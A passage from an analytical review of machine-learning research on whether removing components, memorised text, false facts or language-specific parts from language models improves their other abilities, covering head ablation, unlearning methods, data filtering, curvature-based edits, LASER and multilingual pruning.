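The general score is the average of four benchmarks of knowledge, science questions, reading and common sense. It fell in all 24 combinations of model and skill, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with an average fall of 1.3. Many of these falls are too small to mean much alone, but if removing a skill had no effect on the rest, we would expect the score to rise in about half of the 24 combinations. One of the four benchmarks could still have improved while the average fell.

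This is compatible with the gains Nguyen and colleagues found, because they chose heads whose removal helped a task, while Bair and colleagues chose heads whose removal hurt one. A few heads may interfere with reading comprehension, but the heads that matter most to mathematics or swearing don't seem to be among them.

One of the two exceptions in Bair and colleagues' data comes from ProxySPEX, a rival method for choosing heads, which they tried on mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the five heads it chose lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points and raised the general score by 4.7. ProxySPEX chose the heads for their effect on mathematics, so the rise can't be explained by picking the luckiest result on the general benchmarks. But this is a single run without a random control, and switching off heads chosen by their own method lowered GSM8K by nearly the same amount and lowered the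 general score by 1.1. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, and the experiment would be well worth repeating.

The other exception is a head in the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. When it was removed, the mathematics score fell by 40.5 points and the programming score by 43.5, while the average score for swearing and rhyming rose by 21.3. This head is one of the universal heads, and removing these often makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. The swearing and rhyming average might have risen because the output became less controlled.

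Even a removal that looks selective can take away something other than the named subject. Bair and colleagues also looked for heads involved in hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced scores on all three subjects to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test in a similar multiple-choice format, fell to the same level, but scores on the other general benchmarks were not affected. They suggest that the head is used for answering questions in a particular format, not for knowledge of any subject.

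Results from vision-language models are similar. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), switching off the heads most important for classifying objects also badly damaged the models' ability to locate objects, even though the two tasks relied mostly on different heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested removing heads whose estimated contribution to locating objects and judging spatial relations was negative. Performance gradually declined, by amounts that differed between models, although it should have improved if those heads were simply harmful.

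### Unlearning false facts

Removing false information may improve a model more. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning misinformation restores the correct knowledge it displaced. They started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of questions about 1,051 facts concerning 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims about those people, such as the wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. In some versions, the passages also contained true statements about unrelated things. Accuracy fell to 61.5% when the passages contained only false claims and to 44.5% when they contained the most unrelated material.

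Next, they tried three unlearning methods on the corrupted models, without showing the models the correct facts. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely, lowered accuracy further in all six versions. A method that pushes the model's predictions away from those of the corrupted model did little better. The third, negative preference optimisation (NPO), brought accuracy back to between 62.8% and 64.9% in every version, a gain of 19.5 points in the most corrupted one.

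The difference probably comes from when each method stops pushing. For each token of the unwanted text, NPO minimises a quantity proportional to

log(1 + (P/P_c)^β),

where P is the probability the model now gives that token, P_c is the probability the corrupted model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Once P is far below P_c, this is close to zero and there is little left to gain by lowering P further. Gradient ascent minimises log P, which has no lower limit, so the pressure continues after the false claim has gone. In one corrupted version, NPO recovered 73% of the facts that the clean model had known and the corrupted model got wrong. Gradient ascent recovered 21% and replaced most of the others with new errors.

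Accuracy also depended on which text the model unlearned. It was 47.5% when Rezaei and colleagues applied gradient ascent only to the false claims, and 35.3% when they also applied it to the true statements around them.

NPO's gains are large and consistent, but they only repair damage, since no unlearned model did better than the model that had never seen the misinformation. The experiment also made repair unusually easy. The model learned the false claims through a small set of added weights while its original weights stayed frozen, and unlearning adjusted the same added weights, so setting them to zero would have restored the clean model exactly. Misinformation that a model learns during its original training, along with everything else, might be much harder to undo.

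### Gains that need further training

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the model on the task that was supposed to improve. Forgetting might instead make a model better at learning something new. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Learning With Forgetting, a method that trains a model on one task while making it unlearn another.

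They can't see the data the model originally learned from, so they give it questions from the task to be forgotten and treat its answers as a record of what it knows. They then score each answer x by how much it seems to conflict with the task to be learned:

FC(x) = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − α ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is one of the model's weights, and the term with α is the change that one training step on x would make to it. The weight's value after ordinary training on the new task is θᵢ*, and Fᵢ measures how much the new task depends on that weight. A high score means learning x would leave important weights far from the values that suit the new task. During training, the model unlearns one high-scoring answer by gradient ascent for every seven examples it learns.

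The tasks were school mathematics, elementary science, judging the sentiment of a sentence, dentistry and psychology. The method worked most reliably when the model learned one task and forgot a mixture of the other four.

| Learned task | 1B model, ordinary training | 1B model, with forgetting | 8B model, ordinary training | 8B model, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7% | 21.1% | 56.6% | 59.1% |
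| Science | 43.0% | 45.4% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| Sentiment | 49.6% | 50.6% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Dentistry | 36.9% | 37.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Psychology | 46.4% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 81.3% |

All ten results are gains, averaging about two points, and a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved slightly on all five tasks. This consistency is the best evidence for the method. When the 1B model forgot one task at a time, 18 of 20 pairs of forgotten and learned tasks also showed gains. The count overstates the evidence, because all four results for a learned task share one ordinary training run as their baseline. If that run went badly, all four would look like gains.

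If the model learns better because harmful knowledge is gone, removing that knowledge before training should work too. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, 14 of 25 combinations did worse than ordinary training, and forgetting mathematics first reduced the science score by 66%. They attribute such collapses to unlearning that damaged more basic knowledge. But when they spread the same proportion of unlearning through training at random rather than regular intervals, 17 of 25 combinations did worse. It is hard to see why losing knowledge would help only if it happened on a regular schedule.

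Some of the forgetting was also superficial. A model that learned mathematics while forgetting science questions stopped choosing from lists of options. When asked to judge the sentiment of a film review, it discussed the review sensibly and then answered "(6 - 2 - 2) = 2". It had apparently learned to avoid the multiple-choice format, since mathematics was the only task that didn't use it. In the remaining combinations, Jiang and colleagues found that performance on tasks the model was neither learning nor forgetting was worse than with ordinary training in nine of twelve cases.

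The benefit nearly disappeared in translation, where the main quality score never changed by more than half a percent. In another test, the model learned to solve mathematics problems in one language while forgetting how to solve them in others. Forgetting Chinese, Spanish or Turkish reduced accuracy in Italian by a relative 25% to 35%, while forgetting all the other languages together raised it by 25%. These large swings make the two-point average gain in the main experiment seem less reliable. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of that gain is due to chance.

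Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, suggest a more specific thing for a model to forget, which is the co-occurrence of words. A model trained on plain statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" may learn only that the words go together. After training on such statements about invented facts, Llama 3 8B answered direct questions perfectly but got only 38.8% right on questions that required combining two facts. When the training text conveyed the same facts indirectly, it got 92.5% of those questions right.

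One study found that word associations were mainly in the middle layers, while the more useful form of the facts was in the lowest third of the layers. The researchers therefore reset some of the newly trained weights to make the model forget the associations, then trained it again on the same kind of text. This improved its reasoning with the facts. The result shows how forgetting can help a model learn even when it isn't short of capacity. It isn't evidence that losing one subject helps with another, because the reset removes a shortcut to the same facts the model is learning.

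### Leaving a subject out from the start

Any method that edits a trained model may damage it, and the damage could hide any benefit from removing the subject. Training a new model without the subject avoids this problem and leaves whatever capacity the subject would have used for other subjects.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. In one version, they removed whole documents about medicine. In another, they kept the documents but didn't train the model to predict the medical tokens. In a third, they did the same and also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

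Filtering tokens left the largest models scoring close to chance on two medical exams. With the blank marker, their error on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects stayed about the same, and scores in biology fell slightly. If learning medicine had used up capacity that other subjects needed, those scores should have risen.

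Models trained on protein sequences instead of text show a similar result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared models originally trained with and without viral proteins, after fine-tuning both on the same data. Each model was scored by how well its predictions ranked laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The model trained without viral proteins scored 0.063 lower on viral proteins. It scored 0.010 lower on other proteins, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.029 lower to 0.007 higher, so any benefit to them was probably very small.

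These results don't rule out competition for capacity. The models may have had capacity to spare, in which case freeing more would make no difference. Models also learn things from medical text that are useful in biology, and losing them could cancel out a gain. *DETER* (2026), another study of medical filtering, points out that filters also remove useful material on other subjects when they wrongly classify it as medical.

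Small differences in scores between separately trained models can also come from how familiar each model is with a test's format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes models trained without text related to dangerous biology, warns that this familiarity can account for much of the difference. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave their models extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Scores then rose significantly on one general benchmark and fell slightly on others.

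Removing bad text, as opposed to a subject, does help. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models on 172 billion tokens chosen for quality, and they did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. But the filtered models had better text to learn from, so the gain may have nothing to do with freed capacity. More direct evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), who found in experiments with artificial data that junk significantly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. Medical text, unlike junk, teaches a model things it can use elsewhere, as the small loss in biology suggests.

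Rathi and Radford found one benefit of leaving medicine out, but only after they trained their models further to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen blank markers in place of medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford think the task became easier because the model only had to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. However, the models trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

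## Does removing memorised text help a model reason?

Language models memorise some of their training text and, given the start of a passage, can reproduce the rest word for word. OLMo-2, whose training data is public, can recite Bible verses, HTML tutorials and the notices at the bottom of web pages. Little of this text looks useful for reasoning, so deleting the weights used to recite it might leave reasoning unharmed or even improve it. Merullo and colleagues tried to find those weights using loss curvature.

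### Why memorisation looks flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorised examples to sharp curvature. If a model has stored an exact string, a small change to the weights it uses to recall that string makes its error on the example jump. Error rises less on an example that the model handles by a general rule. Merullo and colleagues average curvature over a large sample of text, so they delete the flattest directions, even though the earlier research seems to suggest deleting the sharpest.

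Averaging curvature over many examples can make the directions that store memorised text look flatter than those that serve general skills, even when each is sharply curved for its own example. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 examples, each using its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the others. Another direction serves a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for every example. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, each memorising direction has a curvature of 100/1,000, or 0.1, which is a tenth of the general direction's.

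### Finding and deleting the flat components

Exact curvature is impractical to compute. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, and a table of the curvature for every pair of them would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation that other researchers developed to speed up training.

Suppose a weight matrix W receives an activation vector a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, meaning how the loss responds to small changes in that output. Adding a small amount ε of a component uvᵀ to W changes the loss by about ε(u·g)(v·a). The curvature along that component is roughly the average of (u·g)²(v·a)² over the data. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, which gives

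curvature along uvᵀ ≈ E[(u·g)²] × E[(v·a)²],

where E means an average over the data. This requires only two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations and G = E[ggᵀ] for the gradients. For the matrix above, each has a million entries. Merullo and colleagues filled them in by running about 20 million tokens of text through the model.

The eigenvectors of G and A supply the components. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the component uᵢvⱼᵀ has a curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The matrix is a weighted sum of all these components:

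W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The researchers rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, they kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit doesn't require a list of passages to forget, but the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

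### What OLMo-2 lost and kept

Before the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B exactly recited 99.9% of a test set of memorised training passages; afterwards, it recited 3.4%. On famous quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With BalancedSubnet, a rival method that trains on a list of passages to forget, the model still recited 6.0% of the training passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

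Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without one | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |

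One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage to mathematics can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The intact model works out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, writes "20 + 80 + 160" and correctly answers 260. The edited model writes the same reasoning word for word but gives the total as 220.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either would produce low average curvature, so the edit can't distinguish them. The edit's effect on facts depends on how common they are. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original level. A direction that few texts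 use has low average curvature, whether it holds a web page's boilerplate or a useful fact.

Two later methods, *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026), use the same flatness to add knowledge instead of removing it. They use K-FAC to find low-curvature directions and write new knowledge into them, because changes there should do little harm to what the model already does. Removing components in such directions can still damage arithmetic, because flatness only guarantees that small changes do little harm on average. Deleting thousands of components is a large change, and arithmetic contributes little to an average over general text.

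### Did logical reasoning improve?

The 106% at the top of the range comes from Boolean expressions, one of 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. The edit raised the score on five tasks, left four unchanged and lowered eighteen. The average score fell by 2.4 points. Much of that drop comes from two tasks, arithmetic and counting objects, but the other 25 still lost a point on average.

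The individual gains look like chance. The Boolean scores seem to come from a test of 250 questions, in which case the 4.8-point gain would be 12 more correct answers, or about 1.3 standard errors by the cautious formula used earlier. Other tasks come in several sizes, so we can check whether a gain holds across them. In logical deduction, the model has to put objects in order from a few clues. The edit raised the score by 4.4 points with three objects, made no difference with five and lowered the score by 2.4 points with seven. A real improvement in deduction probably wouldn't disappear as the puzzles grew. BalancedSubnet had nearly the reverse effect, raising the score by 0.4 points with three objects, lowering it by 2.4 with five and raising it by 3.2 with seven.

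Even the example that Merullo and colleagues chose to illustrate better Boolean reasoning is doubtful evidence of it. The expression "False or not (True) and False" is false. The intact model answers "True" and the edited model answers "False", but both wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reaches the right answer despite this mistake because it then combines the result with the final "False" using "and", whereas the intact model makes a second mistake by using "or".

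The experiment is good evidence that most logical reasoning survives the loss of recitation. It provides little evidence that reasoning gets better.

### When the memorised content is false

The same edit clearly improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. A model can only learn such labels by memorising them. The researchers then deleted low-curvature components from the first and last of the model's 12 layers. For comparison, they also deleted components by size instead of curvature.

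| Version | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Small components deleted | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Flat components deleted | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This comes close to meeting the conditions for a side benefit. The targeted ability collapsed, and accuracy rose on images the model had never seen. There was no random control, but the size-based edit partly serves as one, since it removed just as much memorisation and gained only 0.8 points. It also shows that forgetting the wrong labels isn't enough, because the edit must also spare the components that recognise objects.

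The gain is clearer here than in OLMo-2 because the memorised content was wrong. When a model forgets a true fact, it loses a correct answer that was probably consistent with its general abilities anyway. But if a photograph of a dog is labelled "teapot", the memorised label conflicts with the model's general ability to recognise dogs. Deleting the label removes the error and allows the model to rely on that ability instead. This may also help it classify new photographs that resemble the mislabelled one.

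The gain comes from repairing damage, as it did in RESTOR, which unlearned false claims about famous people. A classifier trained on correct labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the performance lost to the wrong labels. Most text that a language model memorises is not false in this way, so deleting it does not repair comparable damage.

### LASER and the pull of common words

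Two years earlier, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had found that deleting small components could improve a language model's answers. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), writes a weight matrix as

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the singular value σᵢ is the size of the i-th component, and keeps only the largest. Unlike K-FAC, this takes no account of the inputs the matrix receives or of how much the loss depends on each component.

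For each model and dataset, Sharma and colleagues used 20% of the questions to choose which matrix to reduce and by how much, then tested the result on the other 80%. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of three models and eight datasets, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in the other. The best edits were usually in the MLPs of later layers, and reducing early MLPs hurt performance.

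| Model | Test | Intact | After LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-J | HotPotQA (harder open-ended questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-J | Inferring gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | FEVER (judging whether claims are true) | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Epistemic reasoning | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Llama's improvement in the last row looks like the best evidence that LASER helps reasoning, but the edit may only have changed which answer Llama prefers. The task is to decide whether one statement about people's beliefs follows from another, and it has two possible answers. RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1% on it before the edit, most likely because both always gave the same answer, which is correct 37.1% of the time. A model that always gave the other answer would score 62.9%, very close to Llama's 63.4%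 after LASER.

When GPT-J answered a CounterFact question correctly only after LASER, its original answer was often a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues then reversed the edit, keeping only the small components. The model now produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that large and small components favour different answers, that this conflict produces a generic word, and that removing the small components allows the model to give the better answer.

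However, a generic word is not always a mistake. A model completing "Madrid is located in" might write "the north of Spain", which is grammatical and names the right country, although Madrid is not in the north. CounterFact scores only the next token, here "the", so a model that would have reached the answer a few words later gets no credit. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving the answer sooner, without recalling any more than before.

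This may also explain why LASER helped most with facts that are rare in the training data, while the curvature edit damaged rare facts most. GPT-J scored 13% on CounterFact before the edit, so many answers it had learned weakly could surface once common words no longer outranked them. OLMo-2 already answered about 75% of the questions on factual relations correctly and had much less room to improve. The LASER edits were also chosen to improve question-answering accuracy, whereas the curvature edit was chosen to suppress recitation.

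Small components aren't always noise. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Deleting the smallest fifth of its components increased the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting a random fifth did. Even the low end is a noticeable loss in predictive accuracy.

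### Why common words end up in MLP layers

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a small model to observe how the conflict develops. Each training sequence contains a trigger token, followed half the time by a target token and half the time by a noise token that stands in for "the" and is the same in every sequence. The target changes between sequences, so the model has to find it by looking earlier in the sequence.

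The trained model predicts the noise token about half the time, matching its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the MLP from the second of its two layers, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the link between trigger and noise, while attention had learned to find the target.

They also prove, for a simpler one-layer model, why the MLP learns the noise while attention learns to find the target. Let α be the frequency of the noise token, N the number of ordinary tokens and η the learning rate. After one training step from zero, the MLP favours the noise token by about ηα, and attention favours it by only about ηα/N. With the 65 tokens of their experiment, the MLP would learn the noise 65 times faster at the same learning rate. Once the MLP has learned the noise, attention gains more from learning to find the target.

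Real models learn in a similar order. Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, begins to predict "the" after about ten steps but learns to pick the right name from a sentence only after about 2,000. Given "Madrid is located in", it assigns "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After LASER, "the" falls to 2.7% and "Spain" rises to 30.0%. But Chen and colleagues point out that the unedited model also produces "Spain" when given "Madrid is located in the country of".

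Prompting seems to replace LASER's benefit on GSM8K too. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised the score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%. The gain fell to 2.2 points with two examples, and with four or eight, LASER slightly lowered the score. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern, with smaller gains. Worked examples probably steer a model away from generic continuations without the edit. Phi-3's best score, 82.7%, came from the unedited model with eight examples.

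### Pruning heads instead of MLPs

Recitation also depends on attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, started by looking for attention heads that a model can do without, rather than for memorised text. They gave each head an on–off switch, kept the weights fixed, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured recitation by giving each model the first 32 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 32.

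| Model | Version | Heads off | WikiText perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Intact | 0 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | Chosen heads off | 729 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | Random heads off | 729 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Intact | 0 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Chosen heads off | 396 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Random heads off | 396 | 18.30 | 4,326 |

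Perplexity also improved slightly in Pythia-6.9B. These gains are on text not used to train the switches, and the random control shows that the gains depend heavily on which heads are chosen.

The random control also makes it hard to attribute the gains to the loss of memorised text. Recitation collapsed whether the heads turned off were targeted or random, presumably because one wrong token in 32 is enough for a passage to no longer count as recited. The paper reports identical random-control counts for GPT-2-XL with 558 and 729 heads turned off, which is probably an error, but the Pythia results support the same conclusion.

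Training the switches can itself adapt a model to Wikipedia. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, while the Pythia models' data includes it, which may be why GPT-2-XL gained most. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro didn't test reasoning. They did train the switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points in either direction.

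Their measurements suggest how attention heads contribute to recitation. On memorised passages, heads more often put nearly all their attention on a single earlier position, and different heads more often focused on the same one. In GPT-2-XL, the top token's score exceeded the runner-up's by 7.68 on memorised text and 2.02 on other text. Pruning reduced these margins to 3.86 and 1.76. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and haven't shown that concentrated attention is the cause.

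### Do memory and reasoning depend on each other?

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that recitation and reasoning use overlapping machinery in small models, so removing one may affect the other. They trained a four-layer model to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the 40,000 training problems. At first the model answered even the mislabelled problems correctly, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It memorised the wrong answers only later.

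The model also kept doing the addition. For a mislabelled problem, the correct first digit was readable from the third layer's activations about half the time, and the memorised digit replaced it in the last layer. In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require identifying the mentor first. When Du and colleagues projected the mentor's identity out of the activations, the model became less likely to give a memorised wrong answer, even though recalling that answer does not require knowing who the mentor is.

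Memorisation therefore depended on reasoning, but not the reverse. When the researchers replaced the activations of the addition model's later MLPs with those from before it memorised the errors, most of the errors disappeared and accuracy on new sums was 100%. Deleting everything recitation uses would damage reasoning too. The curvature edit may avoid this because it keeps directions with high average curvature, which include those that reasoning and recitation share.

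The model also had little to gain from forgetting the wrong answers it had memorised, since it already did new sums almost perfectly. False labels had lowered the image classifier's score by about ten points. Whether memorised errors harm anything else evidently depends on the model and the task, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that enough wrong labels would ruin generalisation.

Memorising facts can help a model reason about them. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts by repetition, with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it on ordinary questions about some of the facts, which taught it that [X] meant "mother". The model could then answer ordinary questions about the other facts, which it had seen only with [X]. In a test on authors, accuracy on newly worded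 questions rose from 35% after three rounds of memorisation to 98% after ten.

The benefit for reasoning is less certain. Wu and colleagues tested questions that combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where that person studied. Accuracy was 14% without prior memorisation and after five, ten or fifteen rounds of it, then rose to 36% after twenty. Because the increase appeared in only one of the five conditions, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. When the prompt included both facts, accuracy was 95%. Having the facts clearly matters, but the model reasoned much better when it could read them than when it had memorised them.

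Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report the opposite relationship, in which learning facts keeps a model from learning a rule. They trained tiny models on single-digit sums but withheld those that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, solved all four withheld problems. When its training also included 50 capital cities, it solved none. But it also got most of the ordinary sums wrong and learned almost none of the capitals, so it was probably too small for both tasks. The larger models failed on the withheld problems even without the capitals, so learning facts can't explain their failure.

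### A reasoning core without the facts

Some researchers hope to remove much more than recited passages. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed stripping knowledge out of models to leave a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies, according to the excerpt in Global Advisors' *Quote*. Such a model might be small enough to run on a phone and look up facts as needed. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They found that language models transfer their reasoning poorly to obscure programming languages, and they blame the coupling of reasoning with knowledge.

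The main objection, from the blogger Sean Goedecke, is that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. A seemingly general ability could consist of countless relationships between particular things.

The curvature edit doesn't settle this question. OLMo-2 kept roughly three quarters or more of its score on questions answered from memory, so it was still reasoning with most of its knowledge in place. It also lost a third of its score in mathematics, which any reasoning core would surely need, though a calculator could do the arithmetic. The edit didn't make the model smaller, because the edited matrices have as many weights as before. Merullo and colleagues say only that their results could suggest smaller models specialised for reasoning, and they don't claim to have removed memories completely. Further training might bring the memorised text back.

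*Digital Metabolism* (2026) proposes unlearning facts to reach a "pure neural logic core", while acknowledging that facts and reasoning share the same MLP weights. That overlap is a reason to separate them before or during training rather than unlearn facts afterwards. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a table of stored vectors to a transformer. The last few tokens determine which vectors the model retrieves, and its current activations determine how it uses them. The table can then store fixed patterns, so more of the network is free for computation and nothing has to be deleted.

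*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its models were originally trained on text without the cues that identify particular people, places and other entities. They answered questions about a supplied text more accurately than ordinary models did, and still did well on standard tests of language and reasoning. This supports the idea of a reasoning core better than any of the deletions do, at least for tasks where the text supplies the facts. But a model trained this way can still learn most of the background knowledge that Goedecke's objection concerns, such as that ice melts and that parents are older than their children.

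## Does removing what is specific to one language help a model in others?

A sum has the same answer in Thai as in English, so a model might be able to reason without knowing a particular language, as it might without knowing particular facts. Language-specific parts might even interfere with its reasoning. A model of fixed size can get worse at each of its languages as developers add more, which is called the curse of multilinguality.

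The curse seems to be mild. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, modelled the error in any one language as

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text in that language, and the other symbols are constants. The positive exponent on K means that languages compete for weights. The negative one means that text in one language also teaches the model something about the others. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model needs about 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that English didn't suffer when the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, as long as the amount of English text stayed the same.

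Interference may come from a shortage of weights, but it may also arise because some parts of a model specialise in one language and add noise when the model reads another. If so, removing those parts should help the model in the other language.

### Pruning heads that hurt a language

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, tested this idea on XLM-R, an early multilingual model with 144 attention heads, which they had fine-tuned only on English examples. To find harmful heads, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among members of a team. Imagine switching on the heads one by one in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when its turn comes:

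φₕ = average over orders of [V(A with h) − V(A)],

where A is the set of heads already on and V is the model's accuracy. A negative value means that the head usually does harm. Trying every combination of 144 heads is impossible, so Held and Yang sampled orders, using 512 examples per language. They then removed the heads that were very likely to have negative values and scored the model on separate test questions.

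Their largest relative gain, 24.7%, was in labelling the parts of speech of Chinese words, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about five of the 12.4 points gained may not have depended on which heads they removed. Five other languages improved on this task, and the remaining seven had no harmful heads to remove.

The gains were smaller but more consistent on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average, and 12 of the gains were statistically significant. Removing random heads usually lowered accuracy.

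One head in the sixth layer fits the hypothesis particularly well, since it had a positive value for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 languages. But when Held and Yang removed the four heads that hurt English, including this one, accuracy on Swahili fell by only 0.1 points, or about five questions in 5,000. Accuracy improved in every other language, including English. These heads may simply have been bad for the task, regardless of language.

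### Removing one language and testing the others

Newer studies remove the parts of a model that serve one language and directly measure how well it does in the others. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used a model in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each of eight languages, they found the experts that the router chose mainly for that language and blocked them. The table shows average scores on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

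| Layers where experts were blocked | Accuracy in that language | Accuracy in the other languages | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 83.3% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 84.2% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 84.2% | 56.9% |

Wherever the researchers blocked one language's experts, accuracy in the other languages fell slightly. It should have risen if those experts had been interfering with the other languages. The router may already prevent interference by seldom sending other languages to those experts, but models without a router show much the same pattern. *LangFIR* (2026) projected out two language-specific directions at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. The model got worse at predicting text in the targeted language, with negligible effects on other languages. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) likewise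 found that switching off one language's neurons had little effect on other languages.

### Weakening the language signal

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) reduced the signal that marks a question as Thai or French, then tested the model on that same question.

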